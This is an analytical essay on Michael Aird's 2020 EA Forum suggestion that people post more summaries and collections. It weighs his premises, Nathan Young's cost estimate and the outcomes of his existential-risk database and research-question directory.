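# Michael Aird's 2020 case for posting more summaries and collections on the EA Forum

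## What the post proposed: summaries and collections

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good, and then give money or choose careers accordingly. Much of its written discussion happens on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a public website. Aaron Gertler, who ran the site for three years, worked on it at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement.

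On 9 March 2020, Michael Aird (username MichaelA) published a short, informal post on the EA Forum, *Suggestion: EAs should post more summaries and collections*. He recommended that more people in the effective altruism movement post summaries of useful ideas, and collections of quotes, sources, definitions or terms. He added that collections take little effort for someone already learning about a topic, and that both formats make the topic easier for the next person to learn.

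Aird was new to the field when he wrote the post. He had opened his page for brief notes, *MichaelA's Quick takes*, on 22 December 2019, and published one of his earliest full posts, *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities*, on 20 January 2020. In a self-introduction from his time at Convergence Analysis, a group that studies strategy for existential risks (threats of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), he called himself "pretty new to the area" and mentioned one published psychology paper and a job as a high-school teacher. The post reflects this background, since nearly all its examples come from what he had found while reading to learn the field.

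### The problem Aird described

Aird starts from the youth of the movement, of its neighbours such as the rationality community (people who discuss reasoning, and often AI, on the website LessWrong), and of many ideas that both groups care about. Because so much is new, he writes, three situations come up surprisingly often:

- People discuss a useful idea mostly in person, or in fragments across many places, and a newcomer finds no central write-up, summary or list of sources.
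- People use a term without ever defining it clearly, or different authors use it in somewhat different senses.
- Different authors introduce different terms for similar or related things, and do not mention each other's terms.

As a result, Aird thinks, people find it harder to learn from and build on one another's work. He names three specific problems that may follow: people redo work, terms multiply for a single concept, and concepts multiply under a single term. The last two are what the complaints about vocabulary turn into as more authors join in, so most of the case rests on wasted effort. Aird is reporting an impression, which he believes many others share, and does not try to count how often any of this happens.

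### Research debt and distillation

In a single line, Aird also points readers to the terms "research debt" and "research distillation", which come from Chris Olah and Shan Carter's (2017) essay *Research Debt*, in the online journal Distill. The first term adapts "technical debt", programmers' name for the later trouble caused by writing software quickly. A field builds up research debt when its members leave ideas badly explained or, worse, undigested, so that every newcomer has to make sense of them alone. Olah and Carter define the debt as "the accumulation of missing interpretive labor", where interpretive labor is the energy it takes to get an idea across.

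The argument is that an author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. Suppose N researchers all want to follow one another's work. Each spends an amount of effort *a* on explaining their own ideas and an amount *b* on understanding each colleague's, so the effort per person grows roughly as *a* + *bN*. It hardly matters in a small group whether the author or the readers do the work, but in a large group a little more effort on *a* can save a great deal on *b*. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours in total.

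Olah and Carter use "distillation" to mean reducing research debt by reworking a complex subject so that it is easier to understand, often with better abstractions, notation or pictures. They argue that refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it, so a field cannot hand the job to less skilled non-experts.

Aird does not address that warning, and much of what he proposes is less ambitious than distillation. A newcomer who posts a list of sources saves later readers some searching, which lowers *b* slightly and barely raises *a*, but those readers still have to digest everything on the list. The warning applies more to his summaries, which are closer to what Olah and Carter had in mind.

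### Summaries

Aird uses "summary" to mean an accessible account of the main points of an idea that others have already discussed elsewhere. If a decent summary exists but is not yet on the EA Forum or LessWrong, he suggests simply making a link post, which is a forum post that points readers to something published elsewhere, often with a short note. If no decent summary exists, or the existing one does not cover how people in EA want to use the idea, he suggests writing one.

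Aird had done this himself on three topics. Differential progress is the idea that the order in which technologies and insights arrive matters, so it can make sense to speed up protective ones relative to dangerous ones. An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information, such as instructions for making a pathogen. Moral uncertainty is the problem of how to act when you do not know which moral view is correct. Good work existed on all three, but Aird found much of it long and academic, or written for people who already knew the subject.

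The posts he wrote in response vary in length. Aird's LessWrong page gives estimated reading times of four minutes for *What are information hazards?* (18 February 2020) and fourteen for *Value uncertainty* (29 January 2020). He thought such summaries added value simply by putting the most important points in one accessible place, and he did not present them as original research. He covered the concepts more fully than their implications.

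### Collections

Aird concedes that summaries can be challenging and take "a decent amount of effort and time", so he suggests collections as an easier alternative. A collection, in his sense, is a list of quotes, sources, definitions, terms or other resources on one topic, with little added explanation. Making one only requires finding material and judging that it is relevant, whereas writing a summary requires understanding the material well enough to pick out and restate its main points. Readers also get less from a collection, because it shows them where to read about an idea but doesn't give them the rough understanding that a good summary would.

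Aird reports that each of his own collections took "between almost no time and not much time" because he was already gathering the material for himself. He lists five kinds of collections.

**Quotes.** Aird's example is his own *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), which he posted four days before the suggestion. The long reflection is a proposed period, perhaps tens of thousands of years long, in which humanity would work out what is ultimately of value before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading to the stars. Aird had found few public discussions of it. To collect the quotes, he went through every Google result for the phrase together with the name of Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who uses it, and every post he found by searching for the phrase on the EA Forum and LessWrong.

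The collection opens with a paragraph from the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, followed by long extracts from two podcast interviews with MacAskill and a passage in which Lukas Gloor argues that people overrate leaving moral decisions to wiser descendants. It then lists four sources that only repeat these points, three that Aird did not quote because he had not read them properly, and a few related concepts.

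The extracts differ on the length of the reflection. 80,000 Hours, the careers organization that ran one of the interviews, says in its summary that it might last hundreds or thousands of years. MacAskill mentions 10,000 years in that interview and "a million years or something" in the other. Aird does not remark on the difference. Anyone writing a proper account of the idea would have to deal with it, but would at least find the passages in one place.

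Aird hoped that the collection would help people notice the idea and build on it. He also hoped that seeing how little had been written about it would prompt someone to do new work. By 9 March, however, he thought that Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, published the same day as the collection, might have changed the situation.

While researching other posts, Aird kept lists of the sources he found on information hazards, civilizational collapse and the unilateralist's curse, among other topics. He had not come across such lists elsewhere, so he posted his. The EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse* entry defines the curse as arising when any one of many well-meaning people can cause something that, unknown to them, does net harm. The chance that it happens grows with the number who act on their own judgment. One of the entry's examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia.

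Aird posted the list on civilizational collapse on 24 February 2020. It now has one part for sources directly about collapse and recovery, another for broader works with relevant passages, and a last part for things that sounded relevant but that he had not yet read, watched or listened to. Most entries are just a title, an author and a year. The useful part is often the note in brackets that follows. For an interview with Stuart Armstrong, for instance, Aird gives the relevant minutes. He also notes that Nick Beckstead discusses the chances of recovery from a catastrophe without ever writing "collapse", and that the same is true of a 2019 paper by Baum and colleagues, where section 4 is the part to read. A keyword search for "collapse" could easily miss both texts, so a list by someone who has read them can lead readers to sources that a search engine may not.

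**Definitions.** Aird was writing about global catastrophic risk, the risk of worldwide disaster, when he realized he was not sure how people defined it. He collected definitions in a shortform comment on 28 February 2020, and they differ widely. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković count a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, exclude one that kills 10,000, and leave the range between them vague. The Global Challenges Foundation sets the threshold at a tenth of the world's population, which Aird puts at about 750 million people, or 75 times the 10 million figure. One definition from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has no death toll and covers events that could change humanity's very long-term course for the worse.

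This is his clearest example of a single term with several meanings. It also mixes collecting with explaining, because Aird adds what he calls "half-baked commentary". In that commentary, he points out that Bostrom and Ćirković offer 10 million deaths as a clear case rather than a minimum, so a disaster with one million deaths might also qualify.

Aird wrote the LessWrong post *Ways of describing the "trustworthiness" of probabilities* in response to the opposite problem, that of many terms for roughly one idea. Two people may both put a coin's chance of heads at 50 per cent, one after watching a million tosses and the other knowing nothing about the coin. The person who knows nothing should change their mind far more readily given new evidence. Amanda Askell describes this as a difference in resilience, and Dominic Roser writes of "epistemic credentials". Others speak of the weight of evidence,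 of sharp and vague degrees of belief, or of "hazy probabilities".

Aird mostly quotes these authors and adds links. He had considered a fuller post analysing which terms are identical, how the others differ and which works best where, but he had too much else to write, and he calls this one a low-effort version. He is not sure, for example, whether "robustness" means the same as resilience. Readers suggested more candidates in the comments, including a system called subjective logic. One commenter said that it is hard to take anything away from posts full of synonyms, and that comparing the different approaches would be more useful. Aird agreed and replied that the fuller post was a low priority partly because comparison "takes actual work".

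Some collections gather resources in one medium. Aird had made a list of videos, for example, and he mentions an earlier list of podcasts. He also praises other people's lists of research questions worth investigating and of useful things to do besides working at an EA organization.

### The limits he set

Aird "gently" suggests this work to people it would suit, and he expects it to help the community "do good a little better". He adds in a postscript that it might be one small version of Task Y, a proposed kind of useful activity open to people who cannot choose their career on EA grounds.

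Aird would not bother with lists of sources on well-covered subjects such as existential and global catastrophic risks, where a reader can more easily work through a recent paper's references. This limit applies only to source lists. His own collection of definitions is about global catastrophic risk, which has plenty of literature but no settled vocabulary.

One person's list will also have gaps, so Aird ended his collections with some version of a request that readers mention other relevant work in a comment. He hoped these additions would turn the collections into go-to lists for their topics. By March 2020, "a few kind souls" had suggested some.

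On the EA Forum, Aird had published only his collection of quotes about the long reflection as a full post. He had put his other collections in shortform, which were brief comment-style posts on his own page (later renamed quick takes), because they felt too slight for full posts. This made them harder to find, since the Forum displayed shortform less prominently and its search results showed the author's name without a snippet of the text. That worked against the proposal's aim of making scattered material easier to find. Aird raised the problem himself in a comment minutes after posting, and said he was unsure where to draw the line between shortform and full posts.

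## The argument, premise by premise, with the replies

Aird does not set his case out as a formal argument, but the post, which he published as MichaelA, relies on five claims:

1. Useful knowledge on the topics EA cares about is scattered.
2. The scatter costs readers and researchers time.
3. A summary or a list reduces that cost.
4. Publishing one adds little work for someone who is already taking notes.
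5. Many people can do it.

If all five premises hold, people who are reading up on a topic anyway should publish what they gather. Aird supports the claim that existing work is scattered with topics he had searched himself, and the claim that collections take little effort with his own experience of making them. He mostly assumes the rest. He gives no case of someone redoing work because they had missed an earlier write-up, and his evidence that summaries help is that he has found other people's helpful. He mentions only in his postscript that many people could do this.

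The comments contain one piece of evidence for scatter. Aird would have guessed that a solid, up-to-date literature review already existed on how to build a highly effective research team. He then read a forum post suggesting that nobody had written one from that angle, and concluded that there are probably more gaps than he would naively expect. This is only one case, and it also shows that people can misjudge how well others have covered a topic. They can also miss a good summary that already exists.

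### Putting a price on the problem

Nathan Young tried to estimate how much the lack of accessible summaries costs the EA community in the EA Forum post *Summaries are underrated*, which the newsletter *Monthly Overload of EA* (2022) listed in its October issue. Young's median estimate is $6.5 million, with a 90 per cent interval of $160,000 to $140 million. The inputs cover a single year.

Young built the estimate in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with uncertain quantities. An expression such as "10 to 1000" creates a distribution with a 90 per cent chance of falling between the two numbers. The model takes the number of people in EA, including that year's newcomers, and multiplies it by the hours each of them spends on podcasts, blog posts and books. It then multiplies the result by four more guesses:

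- the share of those hours that people would switch to summaries (10 to 50 per cent)
- the share of the original's value that a summary keeps (10 to 95 per cent)
- the share of the time that a summary saves, given that it is 1 to 50 per cent as long as the original
- the value of an hour of a reader's time ($10 to $1,000).

The middle values of these ranges are about 5,800 people spending 180 hours each. They would switch 22 per cent of that time to summaries, which keep 31 per cent of the value and save 93 per cent of the time. An hour is worth $100. Multiplying these figures gives a little under $7 million, close to Young's median.

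Young gives no data for any of the ranges, and the podcast range affects the total far more than the others. In the model, people listen to between 0 and 250 podcasts a year. At the midpoint of 125, podcasts account for about 85 per cent of all the hours. If the typical figure is one podcast a month, the total falls to about $1.5 million. Young also calls the existing podcast summaries "pretty good", since 80,000 Hours writes one for every episode, but the model doesn't subtract the time those summaries already save.

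The model also leaves out most of what readers lose by switching. Using the middle values again, a book takes ten hours to read, and its summary takes 42 minutes and keeps 31 per cent of the value. The model counts this as about 2.9 hours saved. But someone who values the whole book at more than about thirteen and a half hours of their time would do better to read the book. A commenter asked which variable stood for the value of reading the material at all, and Young answered that these models were at an early stage and that the explanation could be better. Young also expects that people would probably still read the originals and use summaries to orient themselves faster. If so, they wouldn't save most of the reading time that the model counts as saved.

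A more basic problem for Aird's argument is that Young mainly estimates how much time long texts take from readers. *Doing Good Better*, a book by MacAskill and one of Young's main examples, is long but easy to find. Aird's complaint is mostly about ideas that have no central write-up, and the model leaves out time spent searching, duplicated research and confusion over vocabulary. So the estimate gives some reason to think that long texts take a lot of readers' time, but very little evidence about the harm from scattered ideas, which remains plausible but unmeasured.

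Young proposed spending about $20,000 on prizes for summaries. A trial prize for summarizing *Doing Good Better* in a Twitter thread had drawn four entries in two weeks, at a cost Young put at $183. Young thought $20,000 would therefore buy about 500 threads, enough to cover all the key works in EA, although at $46 a thread it would buy closer to 440. The prizes look cheap even at the bottom of the interval, $160,000, since they would need to recover only an eighth of that.

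It is less clear whether $46 buys a good summary. In the comments, an editor of utilitarianism.net offered $1,000 for a summary of a major philosophical book, and wanted professional philosophers or graduate students from top programmes to write it. That is more than twenty times the price, for work closer to what Olah and Carter meant by distillation.

### How many readers it takes

A summary or list is worth making if it saves its readers more time than it took to produce, even if nobody knows how much is lost overall because material is scattered. Aird gives no numbers for this, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

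If publishing a list takes one extra hour and saves each reader ten minutes of searching, six readers together save as much time as the author spent. A summary that takes 20 hours to write and saves each reader the same ten minutes needs 120 readers to break even. In general, the number of readers needed is the author's extra minutes divided by the average number of minutes saved per reader. *Research Debt* describes the same one-to-many effect on a much larger scale.

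The average time saved per reader is hard to estimate. Many readers would have found the same sources anyway, perhaps with one search or from a colleague, so the list saves them nothing. If that is true of four readers in five, the average saving drops from ten minutes to two, and the list needs 30 readers to break even, while the summary needs 600.

Readers can also lose time. If everyone saves ten minutes but one reader in twenty comes away with a wrong idea and wastes two hours on it, the average loss is six minutes per reader, which leaves a net saving of four minutes.

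| Assumption | Average saving per reader | Readers needed, one-hour list | Readers needed, 20-hour summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reader saves ten minutes | 10 minutes | 6 | 120 |
| Four in five would have found the sources anyway | 2 minutes | 30 | 600 |
| Everyone saves ten minutes, but one in twenty loses two hours | 4 minutes | 15 | 300 |
| Four in five save nothing, and one in twenty loses two hours | −4 minutes | Never pays off | Never pays off |

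In the last row, every new reader adds to the loss, so popularity alone can't show that a summary was worth writing. Accuracy matters more as the audience grows, and it matters more for summaries than for lists, because a bare list of sources makes few claims that could be wrong.

Summaries are sometimes misleading. The *EA and LW Forums Weekly Summary* (2022), a digest of popular posts, had a sentence that called climate change one of the most important long-term problems and then advised focusing on other risks. A reader asked whether a "not" was missing. The summarizer reread the original's conclusion and changed the line to say that climate change is important, but less so than some other catastrophic risks. This mistake was easy to correct because the sentence looked odd, but a less obvious one could have stayed up for much longer.

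The volunteer who wrote *Summaries for 80k Hours Podcasts (and some other EA things)* was also nervous about people using the summaries in place of the podcasts. The volunteer wrote that something always gets lost, and that a summarizer may misunderstand a point without knowing it. Other uses, such as refreshing the memory of someone who has already listened, were less of a worry.

The arithmetic also treats an hour of the author's time as equal to an hour of a reader's, and it counts only time. Someone who first hears of the long reflection from Aird's quotes saves no time, since they would never have searched for it, and the collection's value to them depends on what they do next.

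On these numbers, the case for posting a list is fairly robust. Thirty readers is not many for a public forum, and someone who already has a list probably needs less than an hour to post it. The case for a 20-hour summary depends much more on who reads it and what they would have done without it.

### How little extra work it is

Aird argues convincingly that publishing collections adds little work, but he doesn't make that claim for summaries. Olah and Carter think even good researchers mostly neglect distillation because it isn't worthwhile for them to divert energy from pursuing results. A newcomer with no results to pursue gives up less by distilling, which may be why the suggestion suited Aird so well.

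Young instead says that people don't write summaries because they get neither money nor prestige for it. One commenter, who wrote a newsletter of summaries, disagreed, saying that writing them was a major reason they had prestige and access to resources, and that the problem was probably that good summaries are hard to write. If so, prizes would bring in more summaries, but not necessarily many more good ones.

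Jamie Harris commented on Aird's post six days after it appeared, proposing something between a list and a full summary. Harris suspected that people sometimes spend 10 to 40 hours reading about a sub-topic just to inform a decision of their own. Writing up their notes as a short literature review, and editing them for clarity at the end, would not take much longer. If the write-up takes five extra hours and saves even one other person ten hours of the same reading, it saves time overall.

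Aird liked the idea and added that such reviews would be most valuable where nobody outside EA had written one, either because the topic is obscure or because people in EA want an unusual angle on it. For example, he thought there might already be a good review of hiring in general, but perhaps none on hiring for nonprofits that operate like start-ups. Where a good review exists, a link post with a few key points might capture much of the value.

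Harris also warned that presenting notes as a literature review can make the author look over-confident, even with plenty of caveats, and invites accusations of low rigour.

Harris's own reviews are an example. Animal Advocacy Careers, a new nonprofit that works on hiring and skills in animal advocacy, published them on 5 March 2020 to prepare for a project on management and leadership training. Harris warned that the evidence was almost entirely correlational, so it could not establish that good leadership causes success, but still found it intuitively likely that it does. A reader objected that the causation may run the other way, because people rate a chief executive's character more highly when the company's share price is up. In reply to a further question, Harris said the research had been "very brief" and had relied mostly on reviews and meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier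 studies.

Another reader asked what "results" training had supposedly improved by 0.6 standard deviations, a seemingly huge effect. They had checked the meta-analyses and still could not tell. The review saved them no time on this question, but it did make the problem public, which private notes would not have done.

Aaron Gertler endorsed Aird's recommendation the day it appeared. He was gathering material for the next edition of the EA Handbook, an introductory set of readings, and said he would look for chances to post some of it on the Forum. He was the kind of person Aird had in mind, since he already had much of the material. His support shows that the people running the site welcomed such posts, but he offered no evidence about how useful readers would find them.

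### Reference lists, wikis, tags and databases

Someone could agree that scattered material is a problem and still doubt, for several reasons, that individual lists are the way to fix it. Aird himself raised the first reason, which is that papers already have reference lists, so another may be unnecessary.

Aird had four answers. A paper's references include many works that aren't especially relevant to the topic, and they usually leave out blog posts and podcasts. On neglected topics, the useful work may be spread across fields that use different keywords. And some readers would never have thought to look into the topic, or would have missed the relevant papers. Aird was unsure at first whether these answers were enough. He later edited the comment to say that he was more convinced, and counted the upvotes on his collections as weak evidence, which is right, since an upvote may only mean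 that a list looks useful. His point about keywords is stronger than the upvotes, as his list on civilizational collapse shows.

The commenter saulius thought that collections would be more useful if they were also in one place. saulius wrote that EA Concepts, a set of short reference entries on ideas common in EA, had already done a good job with definitions, though it wasn't clear how many people read it. Other options were to expand EA Concepts, use a wiki then in development, or post collections of the collections.

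Aird agreed that a central directory would be ideal, but replied that EA Concepts did not cover everything and that its entries were short and seemed slightly old. Forum posts go out of date as well, but readers can add newer work in the comments. However, Aird also observed that people rarely comment on older posts, which is a problem for his plan because it relied on readers' additions. He suggested that the people behind EA Concepts could invite new entries from the public and then check them. This deals with the problem better, because somebody would be responsible for upkeep.

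By July 2020 the Forum had tags, which group posts by topic. Aird welcomed them and said that they captured some of the value of collections. But people could only tag EA Forum posts, and many relevant sources were on other websites or in books. Some topics also had no tag. He suggested adding every tagged post to the relevant collection and tagging every Forum post in that collection. If a topic got a tag later, its collection would make it easy to find posts to tag. This is a good reply, but it narrows the role of collections, since a list made up only of Forum posts now adds little unless its author annotates it.

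Aird wondered whether the same hours would be better spent on fewer, more sophisticated collections, such as databases built with a reference manager like Mendeley. He had never learned to use these tools, so he left the question open, and nobody in the thread answered it. A database would let readers sort and filter, but it would take longer to build and somebody would have to maintain it. It would probably suit a topic with many readers and frequent new work better than the obscure topics for which Aird made most of his lists.

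### Whether many people can do it: Task Y

Alex Lawsen's *Can the EA community copy Teach for America?* introduced the term "Task Y" on 21 February 2019. Teach for America recruits large numbers of graduates to teach in American schools. Nick Beckstead had said in a podcast interview that EA had no comparable way to put many people to good use, and Lawsen asked whether one could exist. The EA Forum's *Task Y* entry describes Task Y as an answer to the question "What can I do to help?"

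Lawsen wanted a task with some or all of three properties. First, it should be something people can usefully do even if they can't choose their whole career on EA grounds because of where they live, their qualifications or how much they want to commit. Second, it should be clearly effective and not become much less effective as more people take it up. Third, its good effects should be obvious to the person doing it.

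Collections fit the first property well, since a student or a teacher with a free evening can post a reading list. Summaries fit it less well, because a beginner may not know which points matter.

The second property is harder to meet. The first list on the unilateralist's curse may be very useful, but a fifth would mostly repeat it and leave readers with five lists to compare. Aird's own rule against source lists on well-covered subjects implies diminishing returns. New topics keep appearing, so the work would not run out entirely, but a thousand people could not all do it as usefully as the first ten.

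The effects also aren't obvious to the person doing the work. The author sees votes and perhaps a comment, but never meets the reader who was spared an hour of searching. Aird made only a modest comparison with Task Y, and even that holds mainly for the first property.

Lawsen also worried that an easy task could become a "stopping stone" that keeps people from moving on to more valuable work. This danger seems small, because Aird is asking people to publish notes from reading they would do anyway, and the reading may lead them further into a subject.

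Later discussion under Lawsen's post moved away from looking for a single task. Gertler suggested that there might be dozens of small projects, such as translating, editing or making graphics, each suited to different people. Another commenter proposed writing and editing Wikipedia articles, which is close to what Aird had in mind and would reach far more people. A third came to think that EA's needs are too varied for any true Task Y, though particular causes might have one. Summaries and collections would fit easily on a list like Gertler's.

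### "EAs should"

The wording of Aird's title is part of a wider argument about how people in EA give advice. In *EA should taboo "EA should"* (29 March 2022), the Forum user Lizka complained that sentences beginning "EA should" are vague and leave nobody responsible, because a movement can't act. She objected less to "EAs should", particularly when the writer means that more people should do something. Her example of the better kind was "more EAs should post summaries". The body of Aird's post already uses that form.

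David Manheim objects more strongly in *The folly of EAs should*. He starts from MacAskill's description of effective altruism as a pair of projects rather than a set of claims about what people ought to do. He thinks that, given moral uncertainty, telling people what EAs should do is often a strategic mistake, because it narrows the movement and drives away those who differ on details. One of his examples is doctors who hear that their work "isn't EA".

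A commenter named Halstead replied that EA needs such claims. Halstead argued that EA is distinctive partly because it holds that some uses of money do more good than others, and that "should" can simply mean what follows if someone accepts the goal of doing the most good. Manheim answered that he did not object to the word itself, only to using it to narrow what counts as acceptable within EA. Halstead thought this claim was much weaker than what parts of the post had suggested.

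Neither version counts much against Aird, because nothing in his post implies that people who never publish a reading list are doing EA wrong.

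## What became of Aird's collections and of the suggestion on the forum

In March 2020, Aird wondered whether making a few proper databases would be a better use of his time than making many short lists. Within six weeks he posted one database and one very long list, and in December 2021 he publicly reviewed both. He thought the database had done well but was disappointed with the list.

### The database of existential risk estimates

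In *Database of existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020), posted on 15 April, Aird announced a spreadsheet of every quantitative estimate he could find of existential risk or similarly extreme outcomes. He complained that people kept returning to one source, an informal 2008 survey of researchers in which the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent. He thought most of his readers had probably seen figures from the survey, and believed they had influenced his own change of career. The survey was 12 years old and reportedly had only 13 participants. He expected people to rely on the estimates in Ord's *The Precipice* in the same way, perhaps for another dozen years.

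Aird worried that people would anchor on these few numbers, staying too close to the first figure they had heard. He argued that publishing a larger, varied set of estimates would throw "anchors in many directions", whose effects would partly cancel out, and would let readers see how much the estimators disagreed. He also put a blank version of the spreadsheet at the top of the post so that readers could write down their own numbers before looking at anyone else's.

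The spreadsheet by Aird (2020) makes the disagreement easy to see. As of 20 May, it listed James Fodor's estimate of existential risk from AI as 0.05 per cent and Buck Shlegeris's as 50 per cent, a thousand times higher. For engineered pandemics, Ord's estimate of 3 per cent was 15,000 times Fodor's 0.0002 per cent. Some of that gap comes from definitions, since Fodor's pandemic figure covers only extinction and Ord's also covers other existential catastrophes.

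The idea that the errors cancel out is more doubtful. They do so only if they point in different directions, and Aird gives two reasons why they may not. Most people who estimate these risks already worry about them, and many had probably seen one another's numbers. The blank spreadsheet deals with anchoring better, but only for readers who have not yet seen any estimates, and Aird thought most readers had.

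The commenter ofer objected that a risk estimate of, say, 5 per cent already allows for whatever humanity will do about the risk, so it doesn't show how much difference extra effort would make. Aird replied that he would still choose differently if he learned that the risk from AI was 100 times the risk from engineered pandemics, or the reverse. The database also has a separate sheet for conditional estimates, which are made under stated assumptions.

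The work took more judgement than compiling a reading list. For one entry on nuclear war, Aird multiplied two figures from an 80,000 Hours article to get 0.6 to 6 per cent, and noted that he might be misreading the article. When Pablo Stafforini suggested adding a remark by the physicist Frank Tipler, who thought humans would be wiped out this century, Aird added the quote but left the estimate blank. He explained that someone who thinks something will happen doesn't necessarily mean that its chance is above 50 per cent.

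In May 2021 Aird added that the post should have discussed hedge drift, in which a claim loses its caveats as people repeat it. A table draws attention to the numbers and away from the wording around them. For example, Paul Christiano's remark that his 10 per cent for AI is "kind of a random number" appears only in the notes column. Metaforecast, a search tool for forecasts, later added the database. Its data file, *xrisk questions*, stores Ord's rough one-in-two chance that humanity fulfils its potential as 50 per cent "Yes" and 50 per cent "No".

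Several people used the database. In February 2021 Risto Uuk was studying existential risks, and what the EU could do about them, for the Estonian parliament's think tank, the Foresight Centre. He commented that the database had led him to "a couple of sources" that were new to him. *Some additional thoughts on existential and extinction risk*, part of a July 2020 analysis of how heavily philanthropists should discount the future, endorses Aird's discussion of whether such rough numbers are worth having and does not repeat it.

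In *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates*, Froolow (2022) was writing a contest essay and wanted figures for the individual steps between the invention of AI and a catastrophe. The database had many that Froolow "would never have found without it". It was incomplete, though, and commenters supplied several more figures that Froolow had missed, including some from a spreadsheet in which reviewers of one detailed model gave their own numbers.

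*Database of existential risk estimates* may also have prompted some new work. On 7 September 2020 the user amandango commented that seeing the spreadsheet had made them want more consistent questions, so that people's predictions would be comparable. Fifteen days later amandango shared a LessWrong thread that asked people for existential risk forecasts and links to the database. The timing suggests a connection, though amandango may have been planning the thread anyway.

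In his self-review of 13 December 2021, Aird called the database one of his most useful posts and said he often recommended it and often saw others cite it. He had made it in "not a huge amount of time" while still "very 'junior'", within four months of his first EA Forum post and two years of learning about EA. He gave it as an example of the low-hanging fruit he had pointed out earlier in 2020, and found it "kind of crazy" that nothing very similar had existed before.

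A fairly similar collection already existed in the appendix of a recent paper by Simon Beard and colleagues, and Aird took many of his estimates from there. He discovered the appendix only after starting his database, and wondered whether it made the database pointless. He decided that it didn't, because he had never seen anyone mention most of the appendix's estimates, and because the appendix lacked Ord's figures and those from informal sources. This is good evidence for his complaint about scattered material, since even he didn't know about the best existing collection when he started building his own.

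Aird wanted the database to be a "living document", but it has gone out of date. In November 2025 its front sheet still gave 1 May 2023 as the date of the last update. There, Aird offers to replace the database with a link to a better version if someone makes one modelled on his later database of nuclear risk estimates, which covers only one of the risks. In 2021 he suggested that he could probably pay for the work. In October 2026 the 2020 post was still at the top of the list on the EA Forum's *Estimation of existential risk* topic page, and nothing else there looks like a successor.

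*Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, an unsigned set of slides about the nuclear database, lists as a common problem in this area that collections "miss many things & aren't updated". Readers did suggest additions to Aird's database, especially in its first year, but Aird was nearly always going to be the one who had to check and enter them.

### The directory of open research questions

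Four days after the database, Aird posted *A central directory for open research questions* (MichaelA, 2020), which gathers dozens of other people's lists of research questions and sorts them by field, from animal welfare to technical AI safety. Aird kept adding to it until December 2022. Forum voters have given it 163 points, compared with 130 for the database.

Aird reviewed the directory the day after he reviewed the database. He still thought it was useful, but people had used it less than he would have guessed. He knew of no case in which someone had definitely chosen a project from it and then finished it. The directory had substantially influenced two later collections of research questions, one by 80,000 Hours and one by Lizka, and readers had liked both. But he knew of no clear signs of impact from those either, which he found "surprising and sad".

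Aird had been warned that a list of research projects might get little use. EdoArad, who had published one in 2019, commented the day after Aird posted that nobody had been in touch to take on a project. Going through the list in person with people at EA Israel who wanted a research project also had "very limited success". EdoArad thought that even a small contribution to research takes a lot of time and can be intimidating, and that people find it hard to work alone on someone else's problem. Gertler, whom Aird had asked by email, wasn't sure how often people look at such lists when they decide what to research, but he still wanted one to exist because people had asked him for it.

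Aird had some idea of this from the start. His post originally included a plan to add more to each question, such as advice on how to approach it, useful reading, the skills it needed and perhaps a cash prize for a good answer. He didn't expect to have time to do this himself, and he removed the plan from the post in March 2022. By the time of the self-review he had turned to other ways of getting more research done, such as providing more good mentorship through research training programmes and helping research organizations grow.

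The contrast with the database makes sense because Uuk and Froolow had already chosen their projects and needed figures for them. A reader who picks a question from the directory still needs time and skill, and often money and a supervisor. If it takes two hours to find a good question and 200 hours to answer it, a perfect directory would remove about 1 per cent of the work. A lack of good questions was probably not what had stopped people from doing research.

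However, Aird held the directory to a much stricter test than the database. He judged the directory by whether it led to finished research, and the database mostly by how often people cited and recommended it. Uuk reported finding new sources in the database but didn't say they had changed any conclusions. People who take a question from a list also have little reason to tell whoever compiled it. A month after the self-review, Peter Slattery commented that he occasionally returned to the directory to guide what he researched next. He thought it might have contributed to many good outcomes but didn't name any.

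The directory also reached an organization that could offer some of the missing support. In September 2020 a reader suggested that Effective Thesis, which coaches students on choosing a thesis topic, put the lists on its website. Aird passed the idea on, and three days later he reported that Effective Thesis had basically done it. Students there can at least ask someone for help with a question they find.

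### Uptake on the forum

*Results from the First Decade Review*, published on 13 May 2022, lists the EA Forum's prizes for the most useful and important posts from the movement's first decade ($10,000) and for reviews of them ($2,500). Aird won $250 for his self-review of the database and two other self-reviews, but none of his posts won a prize. The announcement notes that the database and the directory are collections, and repeats his point that such posts are especially easy to publish "when you're learning about a topic anyway". It also praises the self-reviews for saying where the posts were less useful than expected, so the award is better evidence of Aird's candour than of what his collections achieved.

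The suggestion has also become the EA Forum's standard reference on the format. It is the only further reading listed on the Forum's *Collections and resources* page, which groups posts that contain lists of EA-related resources. The people who wrote those posts may not have read Aird's suggestion first.

*Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) covers the same subject as the quotes Aird had collected four years earlier. It links to Aird's suggestion, but Aldred gives a different reason for making the list. Two months before, MacAskill had written that he wanted more people to start learning about work in this area, much of which wasn't yet on the Forum. Aldred also had to cover "ASI governance" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), "reflective governance" and "grand challenges", three newer terms for closely related ideas. Aird had complained about both thin coverage and multiplying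 terms in 2020.

Zoe Williams began posting weekly summaries of the forum in August 2022. Williams explains that they grew out of a task at the research organization Rethink Priorities, where Williams was Peter Wildeford's executive research assistant and summarized his weekly reading. Aird had also worked there, so Williams may have known about the suggestion, but the first issue does not say so and the summaries do not credit Aird. They began as part of a job, whereas Aird had mainly imagined people writing up what they were learning anyway.

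The Forum also lists 75 links to Aird's suggestion from posts and comments, the newest from March 2024. Of these, 45 are in comments, including 19 on Aird's own quick takes page. Those 19 show how he promoted the idea rather than how many other people took it up. Six of them are in comments older than the suggestion itself, so Aird presumably went back to his earlier lists and added the link.

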